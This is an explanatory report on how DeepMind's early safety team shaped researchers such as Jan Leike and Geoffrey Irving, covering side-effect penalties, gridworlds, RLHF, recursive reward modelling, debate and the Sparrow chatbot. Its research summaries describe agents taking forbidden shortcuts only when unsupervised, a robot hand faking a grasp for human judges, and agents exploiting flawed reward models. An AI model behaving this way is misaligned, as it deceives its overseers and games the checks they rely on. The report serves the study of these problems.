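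The calculation compares all pairs of states, which quickly becomes impractical. A six-by-six grid with one agent and one box has at most 36 × 35 = 1,260 arrangements, or about 1.6 million pairs. Adding a second identical box raises this to 21,420 arrangements and about 459 million pairs. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that the exact measure is intractable for anything more complex than a gridworld, and DeepMind could not have changed that by providing more hardware.

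Outsiders did similar work, which suggests that computing power was not essential. Alexander Turner and two colleagues, none of them at DeepMind, generalised the measure to cover how well an agent could pursue many different goals. The DeepMind team then compared Turner's version with its own in a revision of the 2018 paper, and the two performed about equally well.

The company's training environments were not exclusive either. DeepMind released the gridworlds as open source, and Leike mentioned that it had recently released a StarCraft environment for others to use. Access to internal virtual worlds may have mattered more for the 2019 work on instruction following that Ngo describes. Computing power mattered more after 2020, when some of the team began working on large language models.

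### Setting an agenda and supervising others

In machine learning papers, the first author has usually done most of the work and the last is usually the most senior. Leike was first author of the gridworlds paper about a year after joining, and Krakovna was first author of the side-effects paper within about two years. Legg was last author of both. He was also last author of a 2017 paper about corrupted reward signals, which Leike and colleagues cite. Everitt was first author of that paper, and Hutter, who had worked with both Everitt and Legg, was listed just before Legg.

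Legg also knew the practical side of the subject, having co-written the 2015 paper on DeepMind's Atari-playing agent. So usually a recent PhD led the work and an experienced researcher was listed last. But an author list can't show how much Legg taught the recent PhDs. As a co-founder who had started the team, he might have been last author because he read drafts and defended the project inside the company.

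DeepMind's other specialists appear mostly in the acknowledgements. In their 2020 essay on specification gaming, Krakovna and colleagues thank Hado van Hasselt, a co-author of the Rainbow paper, and Csaba Szepesvári, a prominent reinforcement learning theorist. The safety researchers therefore seem to have learned from the specialists more through comments and conversation than through joint projects.

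Krakovna's work on side effects is the best-documented case of someone on the team developing an agenda. The 2018 paper ends with a call for a theory of the bad incentives that a penalty can create, and for a version of the method that works in larger worlds. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues supplied part of that theory in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020). They argued that side effects matter because they can prevent the agent from doing something else that someone later wants in the same place, such as putting flowers in a vase the agent has broken.

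They therefore rewarded the agent for keeping possible future tasks achievable. This can backfire if someone else is about to change the world. An agent in a sushi restaurant might take a customer's food away to preserve the option of using it later. So they added an imaginary second agent that did nothing, and gave the real agent credit for keeping a task achievable only if the idle agent could also have done it. They proved that, in worlds without randomness, this removes the incentive to interfere.

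The 2020 paper also reverses a recommendation from 2018, when Krakovna and colleagues favoured comparing the world with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing on its last step. Suppose an agent opens the front door on its way to the shop, and the wind will blow over a vase unless the agent closes the door. Under the 2018 comparison, the agent gains nothing by closing the door once it is open, because doing nothing at that point leads to a broken vase. The 2020 paper recommends comparing with a world where the agent did nothing from the start, in which the door stays shut.

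As first author, Krakovna set questions, answered some of them and revised an earlier answer. Someone who was only carrying out other people's plans would be unlikely to do this. She had already helped to found an institute, so DeepMind probably did not teach her to take the initiative. It did give her several years to pursue one problem, though a fellowship might have done the same.

There is less evidence about supervision. The author lists of the gridworlds paper, the two side-effects papers and the specification-gaming essay do not identify anyone as an intern. The one intern known from this period worked on Leike's 2018 paper on reward modelling. Leike was leading the agent alignment group by December 2019, which is better evidence of management experience than any author list.

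The team's small size probably helped here. In 2018 Leike said that so few people were working on these problems that he had to stop himself from trying to do everything. In a larger group, a researcher two years out of a doctorate would have had more senior colleagues to choose the problems. But a small team also has few people to supervise and few experienced managers to learn from.

### Partners outside DeepMind

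Joint projects let researchers judge one another's work before anyone applies for a job. The safety team had close links with the rest of the field. Max Harms and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute helped develop one of the gridworlds, and the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord suggested another, in which an agent that should be watering tomatoes can put a bucket over its head and see every plant as watered. Bostrom and Christiano commented on the gridworlds paper. Leike said in 2018 that the team collaborated with the Future of Humanity Institute and had just begun working with OpenAI on technical safety, and he wanted DeepMind and OpenAI to work more closely.

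If these projects made later moves easier, people who had worked with OpenAI should have been more likely to join it. The few known cases don't show whether they were. Leike co-wrote the 2017 paper on learning from human preferences with OpenAI researchers and joined the company in 2021. Martic co-wrote the same paper and may still be at DeepMind. Ngo, who was not an author, also joined OpenAI in 2021.

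Some of these contacts also predated the job. Leike had been a postdoctoral researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute for about six months before DeepMind hired him, so the team kept up a relationship he already had. Contacts also brought people to the team. The people Krakovna and colleagues thank for conversations in the side-effects paper include Irving and Shah, who both later joined.

### DeepMind's reputation

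Around 2017, many machine learning researchers regarded worries about AGI as speculation. To them, a job at DeepMind could be evidence that someone with those worries was also a competent scientist. The job had an effect outside the research community too. Leike had been at DeepMind for little more than a year when Wiblin and Harris presented his career advice to their listeners, and they introduced DeepMind as "the world's leading AI team".

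There is some evidence that mainstream researchers took up the team's work. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) begins its discussion of single-agent test environments with the team's gridworlds, followed by OpenAI's Safety Gym. But the gridworlds had advantages unrelated to DeepMind's name. They were free and simple, and according to Leike and colleagues, nobody had yet published a comprehensive set of test environments for AI safety.

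To isolate the effect of DeepMind's reputation, we would need an equally good set of tests from a little-known university, and there doesn't seem to be one. Turner's work on side effects is the closest comparison. The DeepMind team built on it, so a good idea from outside DeepMind could get attention, at least among the few people working on the same problem. Reputation probably mattered more to employers and researchers who didn't know the subject well enough to judge the work themselves.

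### Which skills carried over to language models?

While the team worked on small grids and virtual worlds, OpenAI built the language models that would soon dominate the field. In *What just happened?*, Ngo recalls that DeepMind's most senior scientists had strong views about which algorithms would lead to AGI, and that the company paid relatively little attention to OpenAI's first two GPT models. If he remembers correctly, DeepMind's only language work around 2018 and 2019 was in game-like environments. He dates the company's serious push into language models to Irving's arrival from OpenAI.

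The safety team's early members had little chance to learn how to train a large language model. A network like the ones in the gridworlds experiments has tens of thousands of adjustable weights, whereas GPT-3, which OpenAI published in 2020, has 175 billion. Building a model of that size requires spreading the training across thousands of processors and preparing enormous amounts of text, and researchers can't learn either skill from experiments on a six-by-six grid. They also couldn't apply the exact side-effects measure to language models, because no one can list every state that a conversation might reach.

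Leike and colleagues also left scalable oversight and reward learning out of the gridworlds, because both were hard to express in that form. These became two of the most important subjects in alignment research on language models. The paper does discuss reward learning as a general remedy for the specification problems, which would disappear if a system could learn a reward function that matched the hidden score.

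The problems the team studied carried over well to language models. In their specification-gaming essay, Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. People judged it on video, and the hand learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it looked like a successful grasp. A language model trained on human approval can similarly win approval with an answer that only looks right.

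Another gridworld tests whether an agent behaves differently when nobody is watching. A supervisor is present in half the rounds, and the agent can tell which. The agent loses 30 points for taking a forbidden shortcut if the supervisor is there, and nothing otherwise. Both A2C and Rainbow learned to take the shortcut only when the supervisor was away. Krakovna's MATS profile lists her current work on "honeypots", situations designed to tempt a model to misbehave when it seems safe to do so. Honeypots address much the same question with far more capable systems.

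*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, by other researchers, gives agents written descriptions of five of the gridworlds without telling them what is dangerous. It also adds five text versions set in realistic office and software work, such as moving a database or handling support tickets.

Anyone could read the gridworlds paper and download the code, so the team's published ideas can't explain why a former member would do better work than someone who had only read the papers. A training effect has to come from things that are hard to learn by reading, such as getting an unstable agent to train, noticing that it has found a loophole, or planning a project with engineers.

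RLHF calls for all of these, because the reward model may be wrong. Before 2020, the members who trained agents from human judgements or instructions, including Leike, Martic and Ngo, probably gained the most relevant practice. Krakovna's side-effects experiments used hand-written rewards, so they gave her less practice with learned ones.

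## How much of Jan Leike's later work began at DeepMind?

Jan Leike has had the most prominent career of the early safety team members who trained agents on human judgements. He ran alignment research at OpenAI and then helped to run it at Anthropic, and in both jobs he worked on problems he had already published on at DeepMind. This makes him the obvious candidate for a researcher the team trained. His papers are detailed enough to show which ideas came from the team, which came from its partners and which he probably brought with him.

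### From Canberra to Anthropic

Leike studied mathematics and computer science in Freiburg and earned his doctorate in Canberra under Marcus Hutter. *Jan Leike*, a profile by the research training programme MATS, gives his doctoral subject as reinforcement learning theory. He spent about six months at the Future of Humanity Institute and had joined DeepMind by November 2016. He told Wiblin and Harris that his application was unusual because the company was still building its very small technical safety team and all three founders interviewed him.

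Leike moved to OpenAI in early 2021 after four years at DeepMind, according to Filan (2023) in *Superalignment with Jan Leike*. Wiblin introduced him in 2023 as OpenAI's head of alignment since 2021, the year he arrived. In 2023 he and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever began jointly leading a new project called Superalignment. Leike left OpenAI in May 2024 and said publicly that safety had taken a back seat to new products, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team*. He joined Anthropic the same month.

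Sources disagree about Leike's title at Anthropic. In March 2026, Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* described him as leading the Alignment Science team. In September, Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, wrote that Evan Hubinger leads alignment science there. The MATS profile, in a copy from December 2025, says that Leike co-leads the team. All three could be right if Hubinger is the other co-lead, though none mentions both men, and Leike's job may have changed between March and September. "Co-lead of Alignment Science" is the best-supported title. The Decoder wrote in January 2026 that Andrea Vallone, who had founded a research team at OpenAI, would report to him.

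### Learning a goal from pairs of video clips

About seven months after Business Insider reported his arrival at DeepMind, Leike and five co-authors published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017), which introduced RLHF in roughly its modern form. They aimed to train agents on goals that people can recognise but can't write down as a scoring rule. Leike, Martic and Legg were at DeepMind, and Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei were at OpenAI. The sixth author, Tom Brown, gave no affiliation.

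Three processes run at the same time:

1. The agent acts in a game or a simulated world, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to collect as much predicted reward as possible.
2. The system picks pairs of clips of the agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and shows them to a person. The person chooses the better clip, calls them equal, or says that they can't compare them, in which case the researchers discard the pair.
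3. A reward model learns to predict the person's choices, and its predictions become the agent's reward.

The reward model gives a number to each moment of a clip, and the clip's score is the sum of those numbers. The formula in the first section of this report then turns the difference between two scores into P, the predicted probability that the person prefers the first clip. To fit the model, the researchers minimised a loss, which measures how badly the predictions match the recorded answers. For one comparison it is

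loss = −[μ₁ × ln P + μ₂ × ln(1 − P)].

The values μ₁ and μ₂ are 1 and 0 if the person chose the first clip, 0 and 1 if they chose the second, and ½ each for a tie. Suppose the model scores the clips 2 and 1, which makes P about 0.73. The loss is 0.31 if the person chooses the first clip and 1.31 if they choose the second, so training changes the model more when it gave the chosen clip a lower probability. Training on a tie moves the two scores closer together.

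People sometimes click the wrong button even when the choice is obvious. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that 10% of answers were random, which amounts to replacing the model's predicted probability P with 0.9P + 0.05. This caps the probability at 95%, so the loss from one wrong click can't exceed about 3.0. Without this correction, the loss could be arbitrarily large.

They also trained three reward models on different samples of the answers, averaged their predictions, and asked people about the clips on which the three disagreed most. They did this to save human effort, but on some tasks it worked worse than choosing clips at random.

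They trained the agents with existing algorithms, using A2C for Atari games and TRPO for simulated robots, and mostly kept settings that already worked for ordinary reinforcement learning. They removed hints about the goal, such as a round ending when a robot falls over, so that the agent could learn what to do only from human answers. Leike's team tested A2C again in the gridworlds later that year.

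| Task | Human comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robotics tasks | 700 per task | nearly as good as training on the real reward |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 per game | mixed; better than the real reward in Enduro, stuck on the first level in Q*bert |
| Backflips by a one-legged robot | 900 | repeated backflips, landing upright |
| Running on one leg | 800 | succeeded |
| Keeping level with other cars in Enduro | about 1,300 | succeeded for much of each round |

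Contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm gave most of the answers for the first two rows, and the authors judged the last three. Each answer took 3 to 5 seconds on average. People judged less than 1% of what the agents did, which made the method affordable.

In the racing game Enduro, an agent earns points for passing cars but rarely passes any by exploring randomly. The contractors tended to prefer any progress towards passing a car, which gave the agent a more helpful signal than the game's score. In Q*bert, the short clips may have been too confusing for them to judge.

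The most useful result for later work came from a test in which the reward model received no new answers after the start of training. A program that knew the real score gave the answers instead of human judges. In the table-tennis game Pong, stopping the answers early sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but never tried to win any, so the same rally went on indefinitely. The reward model had learned only part of the goal, and the agent pursued that part. Leike explained to Wiblin and Harris that, in general, as an agent improves, it reaches situations the reward model has never seen, and the model still makes confident predictions there.

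The basic approach was older than either company's work on it. Christiano and colleagues say their algorithm follows Riad Akrour and colleagues, who had learned rewards from human preferences in 2012 and 2014. The formula they use for paired choices dates from 1952. The earlier experiments used very simple tasks, and the 2017 team added evidence that the approach works with deep neural networks at a reasonable cost.

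### Recursive reward modelling

The method works only if a person can look at two outcomes and tell which is better. Few people can do this for machine code, a corporate network, or the release of a new gene into an ecosystem. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) proposed using AI assistants to help people judge such outcomes. All six authors did the work at DeepMind, where David Krueger was an intern.

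"Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling" assumes that a model can learn what users want accurately enough, and that for many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing it. The paper acknowledges that the second assumption can fail for a yes-or-no question, where checking an answer may be as hard as finding it, but argues that it holds again if the user also wants an explanation.

The user first trains an agent, A₁, on a task they can judge alone. A₁ then helps the user judge the work of a second agent, A₂, on a harder task, and the process continues with each agent Aₖ₋₁ helping to evaluate the next agent, Aₖ. Suppose the user wants an agent that writes fantasy novels. Reading every draft would take too long, so the user first trains assistants to summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop. Most educated people could do these jobs, so the user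 can judge the assistants without help.

In another example, an agent runs experiments and writes a research paper. A second agent checks whether the experiments were done properly and whether the results are new, and the user relies on this review when giving feedback. Leike later made automated research central to his plans.

Leike and colleagues acknowledged two ways the approach could go wrong. If the user forgets to check one aspect of the work, the next agent may do anything with that aspect. Mistakes may also grow from one agent to the next. For example, if each stage kept 95% of the accuracy of the stage before, 77% would be left after five stages. They hoped that agents trained to look for one another's mistakes could stop this growth, but had not shown that they could.

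They also thought that agents exploiting flaws in the reward model might be the greatest weakness of the approach. As an example, they reproduced an Atari experiment by Borja Ibarz and colleagues, who froze a finished reward model and trained a new agent against it. The predicted score rose during training while the real score collapsed. Across nine games, the learned rewards matched the real ones well in Hero and Beamrider but poorly in Breakout and Montezuma's Revenge.

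Much of the theory came from OpenAI. The 2018 paper describes recursive reward modelling as an instance of Christiano's iterated amplification that uses reward modelling instead of learning from examples. It also borrows a comparison from Irving and colleagues with complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are for computers. Finding a route that visits every town on a map exactly once can take an enormous amount of computing, but anyone can quickly check a proposed route. In ordinary reward modelling, the agent similarly proposes something and the user checks it.

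With an assistant, the user can handle claims of the form ∃x ∀y φ(x, y), meaning that there is a proposal x that passes the test φ whatever response y the assistant gives. Each further agent adds another "there is" or "for every". Almost every statement that interests mathematicians has this form with a limited number of alternations between the two, which Leike and colleagues took as a sign that the method could cover a very wide range of tasks. This is only an analogy, because human judges, unlike a mathematical test, make mistakes.

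### InstructGPT

A year after Leike moved to OpenAI, his team published the work that made RLHF widely known. GPT-3 had learned to predict the next piece of text on a web page, so it often continued a user's instruction instead of following it. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) set out to change this in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, which names Leike and Ryan Lowe as the team leads.

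OpenAI hired about 40 contractors. They first wrote good answers to some of the roughly 13,000 prompts in the first training set, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers. The contractors then ranked several model outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts, and the team trained a reward model on the rankings. Ranking is an efficient way to collect comparisons, because ranking four answers gives six pairs. Finally, the team used a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO to train the model to get high scores from the reward model.

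Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to the original GPT-3 about 85% of the time, and about 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples of what to do. They even preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion adjustable weights to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

These figures combine the effects of imitation and RLHF. The comparison with a model trained only by imitation is a better guide to what RLHF added, and InstructGPT won it about 73% of the time. InstructGPT also made up information about half as often as GPT-3 on tasks where the answer should come only from the supplied text (21% against 41%), but it did no better on two tests of social bias. People disagree about whether results like these made AI safer or mainly more useful, but they clearly made RLHF important.

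Ouyang and colleagues cite the 2018 paper for their goal of making a model act on its user's intentions, and the 2017 paper for RLHF, but they follow two OpenAI projects for their method. In 2019 Daniel Ziegler and colleagues used human feedback to change the style in which a language model continued a text, and in 2020 Nisan Stiennon and colleagues used it to improve summaries. Christiano and Amodei worked on both projects. Leike was then still at DeepMind, where he, Martic and Ngo were training virtual characters to follow instructions.

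InstructGPT therefore descends from the joint 2017 paper, but mostly through OpenAI. One of the main lessons Christiano and colleagues drew in that paper was that people should keep giving feedback as the agent learns. The InstructGPT team could have done this by repeating the ranking and training stages, but it collected most of its comparisons before the reinforcement learning stage.

### Superalignment and automated alignment research

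Leike was still discussing recursive reward modelling early in his time at OpenAI. A Towards Data Science interview from that period lists it as a separate topic, followed by one on whether amplification could also amplify misalignment. Leike and colleagues had described a similar problem with accumulating errors in 2018.

The Superalignment project turned the idea into a plan for a particular kind of assistant, an automated alignment researcher of about human level, to be built within four years. Filan discussed the project with Leike shortly after OpenAI announced it. People would have to check the system's research without being able to follow all of it, which is also the problem in the 2018 example of an agent writing research papers.

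In the 2018 paper, Leike and colleagues also suggest that agents that imitate people could serve as research assistants and help with other alignment work. Leike had therefore published both parts of the Superalignment plan while at DeepMind, the automated researcher and the AI assistant that checks its work. But the suggestion about research assistants is one remark in a long paper, so it would be wrong to say that he had planned Superalignment there.

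Other parts of Leike's later work were new, including weak-to-strong generalisation, which he and his colleagues developed at OpenAI. Nothing similar appears in his DeepMind papers. In this research, a powerful model is trained on the judgements of a weaker one to see whether it learns to outperform the weaker one. The setup imitates people supervising a system more capable than themselves. When Leike joined Anthropic, he announced that he would work on weak-to-strong generalisation, scalable oversight and automated alignment research, according to The Verge's *OpenAI researcher who resigned over safety concerns joins Anthropic*.

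Another OpenAI project was closer to the 2018 proposal. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), which Leike co-wrote with Nat McAleese and others, is about language models that help people find mistakes in code. One AI system helps a person judge another's output, as in the first step of recursive reward modelling.

At Anthropic his team has continued to study how to align an automated alignment researcher. His personal contribution in 2025 and 2026 is less clear. In *What just happened?*, Ngo writes that Anthropic seems to have pushed hard towards automating alignment research over the past year, and he expects that Leike played a significant part because he had argued for it for many years. This is a guess by a former colleague who disapproves of the work. Leike told Transformer in 2026 that researchers can develop their safeguards step by step as the models improve. That fits a plan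 in which each generation of AI helps people check the next, but he may have meant something more general.

### A theorist who learned to experiment

The best evidence that DeepMind trained Leike is how much his work changed while he was there. He arrived as a theorist, and within a year he had co-written the RLHF paper and led the gridworlds experiments. By December 2019 he was leading the agent alignment group.

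DeepMind may not have caused Leike's turn from theory to experiments, because his 2018 interview with Wiblin and Harris doesn't make clear whether he changed his mind before or after he joined. He told them that few people were doing experiments on safety and that progress seemed easier than with theory, and he could have come to think so at either Oxford or DeepMind. If he had already changed his mind at Oxford and chose DeepMind for that reason, the link between DeepMind and his experimental work is a selection effect.

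The RLHF paper came out in June 2017 and must have taken months, so if working at DeepMind changed Leike's mind, it did so soon after he arrived.

He had also started on a related question before he could have learned much from his new colleagues. In 2016 he, Krueger, Owain Evans and John Salvatier presented a workshop paper on agents that incur a cost when they observe their rewards. Human answers are costly too, and Christiano and colleagues cite the paper when they discuss which clips to ask people about. Krueger, its first author, was later Leike's intern and co-author at DeepMind, so Leike probably brought both the question and the collaborator with him.

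Even if Leike had already decided to do experiments, he still had to learn how. The case that he learned this at DeepMind is stronger, because he worked there among specialists who could help him. He also watched reward models fail during training, and such failures are hard to learn about from a finished paper.

The job probably did even more for his standing. In 2016 he was a postdoctoral researcher a few months past his doctorate. In 2021 he joined OpenAI and became its head of alignment the same year. Companies seldom give such a job to a newcomer who has never led a team or published a research programme, and Leike had done both at DeepMind. He may also have been lucky, because several of OpenAI's senior safety researchers left around that time, including Amodei, who went on to found Anthropic, and Christiano, who started the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. OpenAI needed someone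 who already understood their work, and Leike had been writing papers with them since 2017.

### What he could have learned elsewhere

Leike was already working on AI safety before DeepMind hired him, so the team did not bring him into the field. The RLHF paper is also weaker evidence of DeepMind's influence because it was joint work with OpenAI, where its first author, Christiano, and its last, Amodei, both worked. Leike was the second author. According to his MATS profile, he "prototyped" RLHF at DeepMind, which is fair, but he did so with OpenAI's researchers.

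The project didn't need a rich employer either. Christiano and colleagues estimated that training an agent on one Atari game took about a day on a rented machine and cost about $25. Five thousand human answers cost about $36 at the American minimum wage. A full study needs many such runs, but a university group could have paid for it. A university might have lacked people with enough experience of deep reinforcement learning, but OpenAI had them too. John Schulman, first author on the 2015 TRPO paper, had worked there from the beginning.

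OpenAI's progress without Leike after 2017 is the strongest evidence against giving DeepMind much credit for InstructGPT. Christiano, Amodei and their colleagues moved RLHF from games to language in 2019 and improved it in 2020. The main technical steps were in place when Leike arrived in 2021. He helped lead the team that combined them and applied them to a much wider range of instructions. The team might have done this under Lowe alone, perhaps somewhat later.

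DeepMind may also have held him back. In *What just happened?*, Ngo recalls Leike arguing in a 2019 presentation to the safety team that AGI might be about six years away. His reasons resembled Amodei's argument at OpenAI that systems would keep improving with more computing power, without any fundamentally new idea. Ngo's impression is that almost nobody at DeepMind except Legg was sympathetic.

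If that is right, Leike held one of his most important beliefs against the opinion of most of his colleagues at DeepMind, rather than learning it from them. He also couldn't act on it fully there, because the company was putting little effort into large language models. But Legg, who had founded the team and was last author of the 2018 paper, agreed with him, so Leike had one powerful ally, and the two may have influenced each other. The only evidence of what the audience thought is Ngo's recollection of the talk seven years later.

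### If he had gone straight to OpenAI

Leike could plausibly have joined OpenAI in 2016, though there is no sign that he had an offer. OpenAI was a year old, Amodei had just published on AI safety, and within months the two men were working together anyway.

He would probably still have co-written the 2017 paper, or one very like it, and InstructGPT would very probably still exist. He could also have joined the first experiments with human feedback on language models. He would have learned to train such models two or three years earlier than he did, so he might have been better off, in technical skill at least.

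Without his time at DeepMind, Leike would probably not have worked on the gridworlds. A DeepMind team that included Krakovna, Orseau and Everitt developed them, and OpenAI had no reason to repeat the work. He also would not have done the 2019 work on instruction following, though it seems to have had little influence on what he did later.

If Leike had not worked at DeepMind, the 2018 paper would be the most serious loss. Christiano and Irving already had their own proposals at OpenAI for supervising very capable systems, and if Leike had joined them, he might well have helped with one of those instead of writing a third. Nobody else at DeepMind had such a proposal, so he had both a reason to write one and the freedom to do it. He also had co-authors there, including Everitt, who had studied how agents interfere with their own rewards. Without DeepMind, Leike would probably still have worked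 on AI systems that help people judge other AI systems, since Christiano and Irving were thinking along the same lines, but perhaps by contributing to iterated amplification or debate, without a research programme of his own.

His appointment in 2021 would also be in doubt. If he had spent those years under Amodei and Christiano, he could have succeeded them when they left, but he could just as easily have left with Amodei to found Anthropic. He would then have joined Anthropic three years earlier than he did and would never have led Superalignment.

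## What do the careers of Geoffrey Irving and the junior researchers show?

DeepMind hired Leike a few months after he finished his doctorate. Geoffrey Irving had already led a team at OpenAI and proposed one of the best-known ideas in the field when he joined DeepMind. Any list of successful DeepMind alumni will include Irving, but he had much less to learn there than the people who worked for him. DeepMind could have influenced its junior researchers far more, though much less is recorded about their careers.

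### What Irving brought with him

Irving has a doctorate in computational physics and once worked on simulations at Pixar. He also worked at Google Brain, then Google's other AI laboratory, and joined OpenAI in 2017. In *Why I joined AISI* (2024), he counts ten years of work on AI and machine learning, including a period leading OpenAI's Reflection Team. He spent less than half of those years at DeepMind. He was still at OpenAI in early 2019, had moved to DeepMind by 2020 and left in December 2023.

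In June 2026 Irving told Reed, in an interview for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, why he came to believe in language models. When he arrived at OpenAI, Christiano was already designing alignment methods in which language models would reason through a problem by breaking it into parts. That summer Christiano and Alec Radford had tried RLHF on a language model, but it hadn't worked yet. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, encouraged Irving because it combined learned intuition with an explicit search through possible moves. He thought language models could learn to reason in a similar way, and that reinforcement learning could then strengthen the reasoning that worked.

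By 2018 he believed this could lead to AGI. He promised Amodei a document called "Language is enough to get to AGI" and finished it in early 2019. He gave this account seven years later, after events had largely proved him right, but it is easier to believe because he gives much of the credit to his colleagues.

### Debate

RLHF fails when people can't tell a good answer from a bad one. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed using a second AI system to point out what is wrong with the first one's answer. Both systems answer the same question, then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. A person then picks one winner, the system that said the most useful true things. Both systems learn by playing this game many times, and after training a user can ask for an answer without a debate.

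In one example, two debaters, Alice and Bob, advise a user on where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Alice replies that the user's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an express service takes only two weeks. The user may not have thought of these points, but can judge each one once a debater raises it. The debaters also follow a single line of argument to its end, so the user doesn't have to read every possible argument about Alaska and Bali.

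The proposal depends on the claim that lying in such a debate is harder than refuting a lie. If so, honesty is the best way to win, even when the judge knows much less than the debaters. Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether the claim holds in a given setting.

They also give a mathematical argument for how far debate could extend what a weak judge can decide. Suppose the question is how many prime numbers there are up to 2²⁰, or 1,048,576. The judge can't check a million numbers. Alice states the total and the number of primes in the lower half of the range, which fixes the number in the upper half. If her total is wrong, at least one of her counts for the halves is wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice then divides that half in the same way. After 20 divisions they are arguing about one number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

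A judge of this kind can settle any problem in PSPACE if both sides play perfectly and the number of rounds can grow with the size of the question. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Irving and colleagues call this an analogy, since they don't expect any practical AI system to solve all such problems.

In their only experiment, which was small, two programs debated which handwritten digit an image showed, and the judge was an image classifier that saw only a few pixels. Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four.

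Irving hired Beth Barnes at OpenAI, and she tested debate with human debaters. They argued about physics problems in front of a judge who hadn't seen the background. According to Irving's 80,000 Hours interview, Barnes quickly found and fixed several flaws in the rules, but then the project got stuck on another flaw, which was that a dishonest debater could win with a long, complicated argument containing a mistake that neither side could locate.

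If an argument has 100 steps and one is false, the honest debater may be sure that the conclusion is wrong but has only a 1% chance of guessing which one. The dishonest debater can then say that a real flaw would be easy to point out. Irving says there is still no good solution, and that other forms of scalable oversight may well have the same problem.

At DeepMind, Irving worked on two other weaknesses of debate. In the original version, the honest debater might need an impossible amount of computing to defend a true answer, and the method could not handle AI systems that behave partly at random. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) introduced rules that remove both restrictions. Under these rules, the honest debater's work grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, even if the dishonest debater's work grows exponentially.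 For example, if the honest debater needs n² steps and the dishonest one needs 2ⁿ, a problem of size 50 takes 2,500 steps for the first and more than a quadrillion for the second.

The paper is dated November 2023, a month before Irving left. DeepMind gave him time and two strong colleagues to improve debate, but he was at OpenAI when he proposed it and hired the person who found its most persistent problem.

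### Gopher and Sparrow

When Irving arrived, DeepMind's leaders doubted that a system could become generally intelligent by learning from text. Ngo said on Manifold, the physicist Steve Hsu's podcast, that they thought it would need experience acting in a real or simulated world. In *What just happened?*, Ngo quotes Sebastian Mallaby's book *The Infinity Machine* on the argument that followed. Hassabis held that language had limited value without a connection to the world. Irving answered that writers live in the world, so their text already contains much of what they know about it.

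By Mallaby's account, Irving wrote a new version of his OpenAI document for his DeepMind colleagues. He also knew that OpenAI had unreleased models more than ten times the size of GPT-2, but he wasn't free to say so. In 2020 he and Jack Rae began work on Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model. *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud et al., 2021) describes Gopher. Others took over building larger models, and Irving led the development of Sparrow.

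Sparrow is a chatbot that answers factual questions and can search Google for evidence. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, started from Chinchilla, another DeepMind language model, which has 70 billion adjustable weights. They gave it a hand-written example of a good conversation to follow and then repeated these steps:

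1. People read an unfinished conversation and chose the best of several replies. If a reply relied on a web search, they saw the search result next to it.
2. In a separate task, people received one rule, such as not to make threats, and tried to get the chatbot to break it. Afterwards they said whether it had.
3. The researchers trained reward models on these judgements. Some predicted which reply people would prefer, and another predicted whether the chatbot had broken a given rule.
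4. Reinforcement learning trained the chatbot to do well on both counts, and the researchers collected new judgements of the improved version.

For the last step they used A2C, the algorithm that Leike and colleagues had tested on gridworlds five years earlier.

Anthropic researchers had already trained a chatbot on human preferences, using a single reward model for everything people liked or disliked. Glaese and colleagues divided good behaviour into 23 rules and asked people about each one separately. It is easier to judge whether a chatbot offered financial advice than whether a conversation was "harmful", which requires first deciding what counts as harm. The narrower question also shows researchers exactly what went wrong.

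People preferred Sparrow's replies more often than those of versions of Chinchilla guided only by the example conversation. People who tried to make Sparrow break a rule succeeded in only 8% of conversations. When Sparrow gave evidence for a factual answer, raters found the answer plausible and supported by the evidence 78% of the time.

Glaese and colleagues also report that training could make some biases worse even as Sparrow got better at following rules. Raters judge one conversation at a time, so they can't see a bias that shows up only across thousands of conversations.

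Irving described another failure in the 80,000 Hours interview. Sparrow had become fairly good at avoiding racist statements when it answered factual questions. The team then trained it to write poetry, and it would readily write racist poems. He cited this as one reason he doubts that good behaviour in training will carry over to very different situations. But he had disagreed with Amodei about this at OpenAI in 2018 or 2019, so Sparrow seems to have strengthened an opinion he already held.

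According to a remark that Ngo quotes, Hassabis had expected Sparrow to fail because reinforcement learning seemed too easy a solution. So Irving was teaching DeepMind about language models. DeepMind does not deserve credit for forming him as a researcher, because he arrived with his main research idea, experience of leading a team and a better understanding of language models than the company's leaders had.

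### Government, a nonprofit and "AI lab blinders"

Irving agreed in December 2023 to join the UK AI Security Institute. He started in April 2024 as a research director and later became its chief scientist. He continued to work on debate there, and wrote *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) with Marie Buhl, Jacob Pfau and Benjamin Hilton. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. They thanked Barnes, among others, for comments.

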